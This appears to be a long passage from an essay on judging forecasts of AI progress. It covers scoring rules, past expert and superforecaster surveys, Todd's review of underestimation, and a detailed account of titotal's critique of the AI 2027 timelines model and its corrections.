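Most of those questions are about politics, economics and sport, and scientific progress looks harder to forecast. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a test called CUSP from 4,760 scientific events between January 2024 and March 2026. On events after its training data ended, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right 79% of the time when choosing which of four technical approaches had worked. It was right 49% of the time when predicting whether a stated advance would happen by a given date, while always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time.

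All six models also tended to predict dates that were too late, by a median of 6.5 months for GPT-5.4. Part of this bias comes from the design. Every event had happened by March 2026, and GPT-5.4's training data ended in August 2025, so its predictions could be years too late but only about seven months too early. One question avoided this problem because the event had not yet happened. In April 2026, when the best score on the computer-use benchmark OSWorld-Verified was 79.6%, the models had to predict when it would reach 83%. It did so in May, earlier than every model predicted.

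The models were better at dating advances in AI than in biology, chemistry, physics or medicine. On 100 AI-related events, people given the same evidence got 73% of yes-or-no questions right, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o, though GPT-4o was an old model by then. CUSP also mostly tested models on their own, without the search tools and teams of models that the best forecasting systems use. These results are a good reason to test an AI forecaster on questions about AI capabilities before trusting it there, but they are weak grounds for dismissing one that has passed such a test. The same applies to conditional questions, on which the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse about a year ago, according to Astral Codex Ten.

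### Combining sources that share information

Forecasters have to check that forecasts answer the same question before combining them. The panel's forecast of 2050 and AI Impacts' forecast of 2042 use different definitions, and only the panel's is conditional on arrival this century, so their average has no clear meaning.

The harder problem is overlap. If several equally accurate sources tend to make the same mistakes, averaging removes little of the error. With n sources whose errors have a correlation of r, the average is as good as this many independent sources:

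n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Five sources with a correlation of 0.2 provide about as much information as 2.8 independent ones, but with a correlation of 0.8 they provide only as much as 1.2. A market price, an AI system that read the price and a superforecaster who started from it may be closer to the 0.8 case.

Adding weak sources can make a combined forecast worse. Wilson reports that in Metaculus' summer contest, the team of the ten best bots trailed the professionals by 0.26 points per question, while a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12 points.

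Averaging forecasts is often the wrong calculation when the forecaster knows what information the sources shared. Suppose a market puts the probability that some model will reach a given score by December at 30%. An AI system and an expert both see that price, and each arrives at 40%. The average of the three is 37%, which counts the market price again even though the other two forecasts already account for it.

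The forecaster should look at how far each estimate moved from the market price, and why. Moving from 30% to 40% multiplies the odds by 1.56. If two estimates moved that far for unrelated reasons, such as a leaked test result and a new data center, the forecaster should multiply the odds twice, which gives 51%. If both moved because of the same leak, the multiplication applies only once and the answer stays at 40%. To judge where to settle between 40% and 51%, the forecaster needs written reasons like those the panel collects, which a market price doesn't provide.

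Much of what people believe about AI progress comes from the same few measurements. Forecasts from a panel member, a Metaculus volunteer and a trend line may all be based on METR's latest time horizon. If that figure is too high, all three forecasts will probably be too high, so their agreement is no reason to narrow the range. A source that does not depend on METR, such as OpenAI's record of which assignments its agents finish, can be more informative than another dozen opinions based on METR's figure.

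## Scoring past forecasts

How much weight a source deserves depends partly on how accurate its earlier forecasts were. Measuring that accuracy requires a scoring rule and a fair sample of old forecasts. The sample is harder to get because people mostly remember and repeat the bold predictions.

### How to keep score

The Brier score suits yes-or-no questions. Suppose Ana and Ben answer three of them about the coming year:

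| Will an AI system... | Outcome | Ana | Ana's penalty | Ben | Ben's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reach 95% on a certain benchmark? | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 |
| organize a conference by itself? | No | 20% | 0.04 | 40% | 0.16 |
| prove a certain theorem? | Yes | 10% | 0.81 | 40% | 0.36 |
| Average | | | 0.29 | | 0.20 |

Each penalty is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Ana was closer on two of the three questions but has the worse average, because squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25 and beaten her. Forecasters also minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. If Ben thinks an event is 70% likely, he can expect a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.25 for saying 90%.

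Three questions are far too few to rank Ana and Ben. If nobody had proved the theorem, Ana would have scored 0.02 and Ben 0.14.

Checking calibration requires many forecasts. If a forecaster gives each of 20 events an 80% chance, about 16 should happen. If the forecaster is well calibrated and the events are independent, 12 or fewer will happen only about 3% of the time, so a result of 12 suggests overconfidence. If all 20 events depend on how good one new model is, the same result is only weak evidence of overconfidence.

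When forecasts are given as ranges, coverage measures how often the outcomes fall inside them. An 80% interval should contain the outcome eight times in ten, with one miss above it and one below. If all the misses are above, the forecasts have probably been too low.

The last measure, pace, suits forecasts of how something will change over time. It is actual progress divided by predicted progress. If someone predicted that a score would rise from 20% to 60% and it rose to 50%, the pace is 30 / 40, or 0.75. A pace below 1 means progress was slower than predicted.

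### Forecasts before ChatGPT

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala compared 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so every predicted date that had passed was too early, and nobody could yet score the rest. The oldest part of the record therefore leans toward overestimating the speed of progress.

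Narrower tasks are easier to score. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes a 2016 survey in which 352 researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or winning at poker. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the answers in 2023 with help from judges. The median dates were too early for six milestones and too late for another six. The only outcome outside the researchers' 90% intervals was AI's continued failure to beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds. The researchers had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, which is the year Alexander says it did.

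AI Impacts asked a new panel about the same milestones in the summer of 2022, and that panel did much worse. By Alexander's count, AI had reached nine of the milestones by 2023, all earlier than the panel's median dates. For eight of them, the panel had given less than a 10% chance of success that early. AI had already reached three of the nine when the panel answered. It reached five more with ChatGPT, three months after the survey closed, though the panel had expected those to take between four and ten years.

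Nine milestones arrived early and none arrived late, but this is weaker evidence against the forecasts than it appears. The earliest median date for any milestone was 2024, so a review in 2023 could only find milestones that arrived early. The eight very early arrivals are stronger evidence, since a well-calibrated panel would expect only about three of the 32 milestones ever to arrive that early, although a single product accounted for most of the eight.

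Alexander suspects that the 2016 panel was partly lucky. In the six years between the two surveys, the forecast date for the typical milestone moved three years later. Researchers seem to have based their answers partly on how many years sounded right for a problem of medium difficulty, regardless of when they were asked. That habit happened to give good dates in 2016, but by 2022 several such problems were months from being solved.

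### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants made forecasts about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened with AI:

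| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Scored as a yes-or-no question, the Olympiad forecast cost superforecasters 0.95 out of a possible 1, and experts 0.84.

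The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected direct air capture to remove 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. The participants underestimated progress in software but overestimated it in physical machinery, so a general slowness to believe in new technology doesn't fully explain their errors.

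Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A good score therefore means little unless it is compared with a simple rule's score on the same questions. Taking the median of the group's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal but did not clearly beat the trend rule.

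Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, found a similar split in an earlier Metaculus tournament with cash prizes. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in compute and in the number of research papers. They also overestimated economic indicators, though by less.

### Two surveys from the end of 2024

The 421 people who answered AI Digest's survey about 2025 came mostly from the audience for its newsletter and posts. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. They should have been among the people least likely to underestimate AI. Epoch AI published the forecasts and outcomes below, from which the pace in the last column follows:

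| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | End of 2025 | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Revenue of three AI companies | $6.4 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.5 |
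| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.1 |

The calculated pace depends on the starting value. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) explains that OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. That model raised the best SWE-bench score from 55% to 71.7%. Measured from 55%, the pace for that benchmark is 0.8.

The announcement also makes the FrontierMath forecast look more accurate than it was. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that the median respondent, before seeing o3's score of 24% at the end of 2024, had predicted a lower score than that for the end of 2025. The close match between 40% and 40.7% depended on people who answered late.

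The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models are. The median respondent gave 60% to a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose, so the median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Epoch AI thinks respondents underestimated how much models could help non-experts with biology. A fourth question, on persuasion, was void because OpenAI dropped the category.

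AI Impacts surveyed researchers in the same weeks, and one of the forecasts it collected became the largest measured miss in the record. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reports that the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054, roughly 30 years after the survey. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in less than two years. A mathematician guided Claude's approach, so a reader could object that AI did not do it alone. But even if the forecast meant unaided work, a date in the 2050s no longer looks sensible.

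Benjamin Todd, who has written about AI timelines for years, had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%. He explains that he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and making real discoveries. Many people shared that view, and it was reasonable until 2026.

### AI 2027 against events

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published AI 2027, a story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In it, AI agents are impressive but unreliable in 2025 and start to automate coding in early 2026. During 2027 AI advances from doing all the coding to being superintelligent. The scenario gives many figures for particular dates, so readers can check it against events as those dates pass.

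Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found in February 2026 that progress on the measurable predictions was running at roughly 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace. Individual measures were far from that average. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, about 20% of the predicted pace. The scenario also predicted that OpenAI's valuation would rise from $300 billion to $500 billion in two months, by June, but this took about six months, until October. OpenAI's annualized revenue exceeded the prediction, reaching about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

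The overall figure depends on how the graders average. Averaging by category gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, which the graders considered a worse guide. The time-horizon result also depends on which curve is used, because the chart they published with AI 2027 contained an error and did not match their own model. Progress was at 0.66 of the pace of the published curve but 1.04 of the pace of the corrected one.

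By July, new data had raised the overall figure to about 75%. In August, the AI Futures Project widened it to a range of 70% to 90%. At 75%, the world was four months behind the scenario 16 months after publication, having reached the point the scenario had set for April 2026. Some of the increase may come from the choice of predictions, because the August grading dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench, where progress had been very slow relative to the scenario.

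Two predictions about public opinion and government action were wrong. Public concern about AI barely changed in the survey the authors chose to track, although they think the survey was a poor measure. The scenario's section for mid-2026 also has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects, but they saw no sign of this.

The authors chose the measures and graded their own work, but they also published their predictions in advance and a spreadsheet of the results, which is more than most forecasters do. The score is also harder to interpret because the scenario was never their median forecast. It described the single path they considered most likely, and they thought events could fall much further behind it than run ahead of it. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030 at the time. Progress at 75% of the scenario's pace is therefore compatible with well-judged medians.

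Their views have since changed sharply. In August, Lifland still thought 2030 was a better forecast than the late-2028 date his old model had given. The AI Futures Project's estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research was then well behind the scenario. In November, after METR's study of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues put the same quantity five months ahead of the scenario. Very little of that change can be real progress over three months. Most of it comes from re-estimating something that is hard to measure. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a skeptic who says METR's report "is missing too much". An estimate of pace based on benchmark scores or revenue is safer to quote.

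### Early results from the expert panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel started in June 2025, so most of its questions remain open. Several of its forecasts for the end of 2026 have already proved too low.

*Introducing LEAP* reports that only 23% of the panel's experts, asked in 2025, expected AI to saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030. Todd, who was on the panel, forecast scores of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. The best actual score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The forecasts were too low however they are scored, but the exact size of the error is unknown because the benchmark changed after they were made. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says that a June 2026 update dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. If many of those errors were wrong answers in the key, no model could have scored close to 94% on the version the panel was forecasting.

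Progress on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a coding benchmark, also outpaced expert forecasts. In late 2025 the median expert forecast a best score of 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, while earlier models had solved three between them. Each problem is worth almost seven points, so there is very little data to show that the five-year forecast failed.

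The panel's forecast of 3 to 4 hours for the 80% time horizon also looks too low. The Mythos preview matched it before the Forecasting Research Institute had finished collecting answers. Todd had predicted six hours, and in October he thought that was on track.

The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026. Todd reports that the companies passed $100 billion in July. His own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading developers may turn out too high.

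The result for working hours is less clear. Most panelists expected Americans to use generative AI in 4% of working hours at the end of 2025. That was a poor forecast, since the share was already 4.1% in November 2024 and reached 5.7% by August 2025. But the median expert's forecast of 18% for 2030 may still be sensible, because the share would reach about 17% by the end of that year if it kept rising at the same pace.

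The Riemann hypothesis result also resolved the panel's question about whether AI would substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The median expert forecast was 60%, which gets a penalty of 0.16, while a forecast of 30% gets 0.49. Neither penalty reflects that the event came 14 years before the deadline. Scoring timing requires asking forecasters for a date or for probabilities at several deadlines.

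### Forecasts that were too fast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss. His advice also depended on hospitals needing fewer radiologists once software could read scans, but radiologists do much more than read scans. Developers of driverless cars also overestimated how soon AI would do a job in the physical world, and the cars arrived years after their deadlines.

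Company leaders have made forecasts too. In December 2024 Elon Musk wrote that it was "increasingly likely" that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025. AI Forecast Ledger marks both predictions as missed, along with Amodei's claim about code. Of the five predictions it had settled by September 2026, only the one that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true.

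The one-in-five success rate is low partly because the site collects the most prominent predictions, which are usually bold. Musk's phrase also gives no probability, so nobody can work out how much to penalize him. The mistake would be modest at 55% and serious at 95%. In January 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. That prediction will be a better test, and it has another year to come true.

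### Was almost everyone too slow?

Todd's review, published in October 2026, covers 18 months of forecasts. He concludes that nearly everyone underestimated AI, with superforecasters and the public furthest off and experts somewhat closer. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He thinks someone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well.

The evidence supports him on benchmark scores, mathematics and revenue. Even the very bullish respondents to AI Digest's survey made forecasts that were too low for hacking, computer use and revenue. Cotra, who came third in that survey, made a time-horizon forecast for 2026 that looked too low within two months. In *Hurtling through 2026* she also reconsidered her prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, though she found the outcome more ambiguous than she had first thought.

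The claim about "almost everyone" is harder to support, because it depends on which questions people asked. Forecasters like benchmarks because they are easy to score, and developers work hard to improve their results on them. Todd himself notes that he and most others correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. If the panels had asked twice as many questions about public opinion, robots or government policy, the overall record would look more balanced.

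His timing adds to the problem because many of the forecasts he scored were for the highest value reached by the end of 2026. Such a forecast can be shown to be too low in any month, but too high only after the year ends. His own revenue forecast is an example, and in October it did not yet count as a miss.

The misses are also far from independent. Five independent forecasts, each equally likely to be too high or too low, would all be too low only one time in 32. If all five depended on the same unknown, they would all be too low half the time. Todd identifies that unknown as whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. Nobody could tell in early 2025, so he often forecast something halfway between the fast and slow trends, and the fast one held. He also made the mistake of treating scores on a linear scale, where a rise from 2% to 4% looks trivial.

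The longer record contains fewer independent tests than it seems to, perhaps only two. The 2022 survey and the 2022 tournament both closed shortly before ChatGPT came out, and the surveys and panels since late 2024 all cover the period when reasoning models spread. Forecasters were surprised in the same direction both times, which would happen by chance half the time.

Changes in researchers' forecasts offer some further support. Grace and colleagues found that the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved much earlier in the 2023 survey, and earlier again in the next one. With no surprises, a forecast date should drift slightly later as years pass without the event. A forecaster who can guess the direction of the next revision should make that revision now. But three moves in a row are a short series, and different people answered each time.

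Todd's scoring of his own forecasts calls for similar caution. He counts three of his five formal forecasts as falling inside his intervals and two as much too slow. If those were 80% intervals, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would do at least that badly about a quarter of the time. He also decided which of his looser predictions were "on track". And being too slow is an easy mistake to admit for someone who has long argued that AI may advance very quickly. He did report his 7% forecast on mathematics, which was badly wrong.

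Past errors justify correcting only some forecasts. Software benchmark forecasts halfway between a fast and a slow trend have failed repeatedly since 2024, which is reason to question a new forecast that makes the same compromise. A forecaster who already extends the fast trend has no reason to adjust upward again. Todd says his forecasts improved after he fixed his two mistakes at the end of 2025, and a further increase would correct the same error twice. For adoption, public opinion and anything that needs construction, past forecasts have erred in both directions, so they give no reason to shift a new forecast up or down.

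### Does short-range accuracy carry over?

There is little sign so far that a good forecasting record over one year identifies the people to trust about 2035. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of long-run risks from AI and other threats. The correlations were all close to zero, meaning that accurate forecasters were about as likely to be worried as inaccurate ones.

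This means that readers cannot settle the argument by following the people with the best scores. Short-range skill may still be useful at long range, since nobody knows yet whose long-range views are right. In the study Hindustan Times described, superforecasters showed their advantage over 300 days, far short of ten years.

Epoch AI found much the same in the 2025 survey. Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate on that year's questions as those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could be chance. Epoch AI suggests that the two groups often agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Ege Erdil could predict the same benchmark results as Lifland and still expect full automation decades later, because he thinks benchmarks are weaker evidence about it than Lifland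 does, and scoring those predictions would not show whose timeline was more accurate.

Questions closer to the disagreement might distinguish the two sides. If one side expects AI systems with high benchmark scores to complete real work soon and the other doesn't, forecasts of how much freelance work AI can complete, or how much of a company's research it does unaided, would show which side was more accurate within a year or two. Testing a long-range forecast's inputs, as Crox did with Biological Anchors, is another early check.

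The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030, eight years after the participants answered. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that general AI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the penalty will be 0.98 for superforecasters and 0.83 for experts. If he doesn't, both groups will score almost perfectly.

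## What evidence a forecast should have to show

A good record is a reason to trust a forecaster, but many forecasters have no record yet, and others predict events too distant to score in time. In both cases, readers have to judge a forecast by the evidence its author provides. They can reasonably ask for nine things: a checkable claim, stated probabilities, open data and code, a backtest, a comparison with a simple baseline, a test of the key assumptions, disclosure of the author's interests, outside review, and a statement of what would change the author's mind.

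The 2025 timelines model behind AI 2027 is a good test case for the list because the scenario reached a very large audience, the model's code is public, and a critic examined that code in detail.

### Rules from intelligence and climate science

American intelligence agencies already follow a similar standard. Under the 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203, analysts must describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives, and explain how a judgment differs from earlier ones. They must also explain what follows if a key assumption is wrong and, where appropriate, identify signs that would change the judgment.

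The directive defines "likely" as a probability of 55% to 80% and "very likely" as 80% to 95%. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, defines "likely" as at least 66% and "very likely" as at least 90%. An 85% chance is therefore "very likely" to an intelligence analyst but only "likely" to a climate scientist, which is a good reason for AI forecasters to state the probability as a number.

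Both bodies also separate probability from confidence. IPCC authors rate their confidence from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how much experts agree. Intelligence analysts may not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. A 50% chance that a coin lands heads is a high-confidence figure that no further study will change, whereas a 50% chance that AI will automate AI research by 2028 is a low-confidence figure that one good study could move to 20% or 80%.

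### RAND's ranking of signals

Sarma and colleagues applied a similar idea to the evidence about when general human-level AI will arrive. They rated how consistent and independent each kind of signal is, which is different from how accurately it predicts a date:

| Signal | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute | High | More compute does not guarantee more capability |
| Capital investment | High | Markets can be irrational |
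| Forecast dates moving earlier | High | Definitions differ and participants may be biased |
| Scaling laws (steady gains from more compute and data) | Medium | New designs or training methods could break the pattern |
| Specific dates | Low | No track record, and very sensitive to assumptions |
| Economic effects | Low | Experts disagree, and the speed of adoption is unclear |

The third "high" is hard to accept, because a shift in forecast dates is made up of specific dates, which the table rates low, and many forecasters revise theirs after seeing the same few measurements. The rating for investment also needs a caveat, which Sarma and colleagues give themselves. The biggest spenders often make the boldest predictions, so their spending is not independent confirmation. The rating for compute is the best justified.

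They advise using forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, rather than to plan around one date. They also want independent groups to challenge the assumptions of influential models, as happens in climate science and economics. For AI 2027, a volunteer did much of that work.

### What the AI 2027 authors published

The model was meant to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. In the simpler of its two versions, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. They estimated when the horizon would reach the length they thought a superhuman coder would need, allowing for AI speeding up AI research.

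The claim can be checked in principle, but at first only someone inside an AI company could tell that it had come true. It was also unclear how the measure related to the claim. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of 10 years of human work, while Jurkovic thought a month and a half would be enough, an 80-fold difference.

The AI 2027 authors did well at stating probabilities, since each forecaster published a full distribution. Publishing the code was even more useful. *The practical value of flawed models* describes a rerun with the chance of faster-than-exponential growth set to about zero. In June, titotal (2025), a computational physicist, published the most thorough examination, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which concluded that the model had weak theoretical support and hardly any validation against data.

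With access to the code, titotal could find places where it differed from what readers would assume. The second version of the model started from an estimate of when AI would reach top human scores on RE-Bench. The write-up showed an S-curve fitted to past scores, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen by judgment. The forecasters agreed that they should have made this clearer. Their write-up did list the chosen dates, however, and titotal withdrew a claim that it had left them out.

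### A curve that reaches infinity

titotal's main objection concerned the shape of the growth curve. Lifland gave a 45% chance to a constant doubling time, 45% to "superexponential" growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking, and 10% to slower growth. In the superexponential case, the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite period:

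4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite around the start of 2029, whatever its value in 2025. The next table shows how long it takes to reach Lifland's 10 years of work, counting 2,000 hours to a year and leaving out any speed-up from AI-assisted research:

| Starting time horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
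| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 seconds | 100 months | 41 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |

If the doubling time shrinks, the model predicts that an AI limited to tasks lasting 15 billionths of a second would become a superhuman coder only eight months later than one that could do 15-minute tasks. A Reddit user tried the shorter starting point in the model's code. The most common arrival date was still mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035 because the runs with a constant doubling time responded to the change. The objection therefore applies to only part of the model, but that part did much to make 2027 look plausible. Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded that without it, a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would be significantly less likely, though still above 10%.

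The 10% figure also had no range. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, the 37 months in the table would become 51, and at 15% they would become 28. A sensitivity test from 5% to 15% would have shown readers a spread of almost two years.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published in December, argues that the nanosecond test changes one input when it should change two. Its reasoning is that the doubling time depends on how capable AI already is, so a much weaker system would also start with a much longer doubling time. This is a fair answer to the nanosecond case, but it provides no evidence for the 10%.

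They gave two reasons for expecting superexponential growth. The first is that an AI better than people at every coding task would have an infinite time horizon, since METR measures tasks by how long people take. Growth with a constant doubling time never reaches infinity, so it would have to speed up at some point. The second is that very long tasks mostly require the same general skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes, so going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks should take less new learning than going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks.

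The first argument is sound if such an AI is possible, but it doesn't show when the speed-up would start, which the forecast depends on. titotal doubted the second argument because AI has far more examples of short tasks to learn from. Past data can't settle the matter either. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points, and both matched almost equally well. One curve reached infinity by 2030, while the other had reached only a few months by then. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* ends with six defensible curves, whose arrival dates range from within a year to never.

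Lifland has since become more confident in superexponential growth and now gives it 90%. In an August podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), the host asked whether someone with different intuitions could just as legitimately put the infinite point in 2045. Lifland called this an unavoidable problem until forecasters agree on a trend to extend. He had set the new model's rate partly by estimating how much harder some jumps in task length are than others, before he knew what his answers implied. This is a good way to avoid steering toward a preferred date, but the result is still one person's judgment.

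### What a backtest would have caught

The model multiplied the pace of research by a factor that grew as AI improved, from about 1.1 in early 2025 to 8.5 for a superhuman coder in Lifland's version. titotal ran the model backward and got a factor of about 0.6 for 2022, which would mean AI was slowing researchers down. The authors traced this to a bug in their code, which interpolated the whole factor instead of only the part above 1, as they had intended. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the code therefore gave a factor of 3.1 instead of 1.9.

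Fixing the bug pushed Lifland's median back by nine months. The forecasters had not run the model backward before publishing it, and they wrote that this would have exposed the mistake. Together, the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few smaller ones moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

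The AI Futures Project calls revisions of this kind normal in a young field. Even if they are, the published ranges should have allowed for them. Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, thinks titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. When measurements are this few and noisy, a good model can miss several of them. A factor below 1 was a different kind of failure, because it contradicted the forecasters' own beliefs about the past.

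Comparing the model with a simple baseline would also have helped. By titotal's calculation, METR's seven-month doubling trend reaches Lifland's threshold in 2035, more than seven years after the model's original median. With both dates, readers would know that most of the difference comes from assuming a faster starting pace, a shrinking doubling time and AI-assisted research, and could examine those assumptions.

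Hundreds of people had commented on AI 2027 before it came out, but reading a scenario doesn't test its code. AI 2027 did offer to pay for criticism, and it gave titotal and Johnson $500 each, which is very little for a 27-month correction.

Lifland told AXRP that 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing AI 2027, and that the timelines model came later and mainly explained their reasoning. Moving the story to 2028 would have taken a lot of work. Forecasters should disclose whether they chose the date before building the model, because a model built to explain a date is weaker evidence for that date than a model that produced it.

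The later model fixes a deeper flaw in the original, which assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, progress would also double, even though researchers use up the easy ideas first. In the later model, each tenfold gain in software efficiency multiplies research effort by 10^m, and the next tenfold gain requires 10^β times as much accumulated research. If m is greater than β, progress keeps accelerating even with no new chips. Critics can now dispute the values of β, which is estimated from the history of AI progress, and m, which is estimated partly from surveys about how much better the best researchers are than typical ones.

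Lifland also said that if AI is getting better at long tasks in particular, its success rate should start to fall less steeply as tasks get longer. He said this did not seem to be happening yet. If METR's data for 2027 still show no change, that should count against his 90%.

### Who paid for the test

OpenAI had funded the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions when it announced its o3 model's score in December 2024. According to Sarma and colleagues, the mathematicians who contributed problems did not know this, and the arrangement became public only on the day of the announcement.

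Access to the answers does not prove that OpenAI trained o3 on them. But a company that can see a test can also tune a model toward it in less obvious ways, and forecasters could not rule that out. The score mattered because people who answered AI Digest's survey used o3's 24% as the starting point for 2025. If an independent test had given 15%, the median forecast of 40% would have implied a rise of 25 points in a year instead of 16.

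A useful disclosure therefore covers who paid for a test, who could see the answers and who ran it. Forecasters should also disclose their own interests, including an aim to persuade. Lifland told AXRP that the team chose to write a story partly because it makes the subject feel "more pressing or real" to a wide audience. Sarma and colleagues disclose that language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of their review's text. The researchers checked every citation because they had found that the models sometimes invented them. The disclosure also lets readers consider whether all three models share a blind spot about AI.

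### Who has to prove what

titotal argues that people should not base decisions on a model without strong theoretical reasons or a good match with data. On this view, whoever predicts rapid change has to prove it, and everyone else may carry on as before. The AI Futures Project replies that carrying on is also a bet. Someone who ignores AI when deciding whether to spend years at law school is assuming that it won't upset legal careers soon.

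titotal's alternative is to choose plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. The authors agree, but point out that this advice is not neutral either. Spreading the arrival of general AI evenly over the next 1,000 years gives it a 0.5% chance in the next five. Giving even a little weight to what AI companies' own researchers expect makes that chance many times higher.

A better track record doesn't prove that a forecaster is right. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year. A forecaster who always says 0% will usually have the better record for decades. Even if the catastrophe comes in the fiftieth year, that forecaster's total Brier penalty is 1.00, only slightly higher than the 0.98 for someone who correctly said 2% every year.

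It is fairer to start from the recent trend, with a range that widens over time, and to require more evidence the further a forecaster moves the center of the forecast in either direction. Someone who expects progress to stall or take off needs to give a mechanism and a date. AI 2027 needed strong evidence because its median was more than seven years earlier than the simple trend implied. It offered two reasonable arguments and relied on a good deal of judgment, which was enough to give 2027 a real probability but not to make it the central forecast.

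### How much evidence is enough to act

Deciding to act is different from deciding what to believe. If acting needlessly costs F, and failing to act when it was needed costs M, acting is worthwhile when the chance of the event is above:

F / (F + M)

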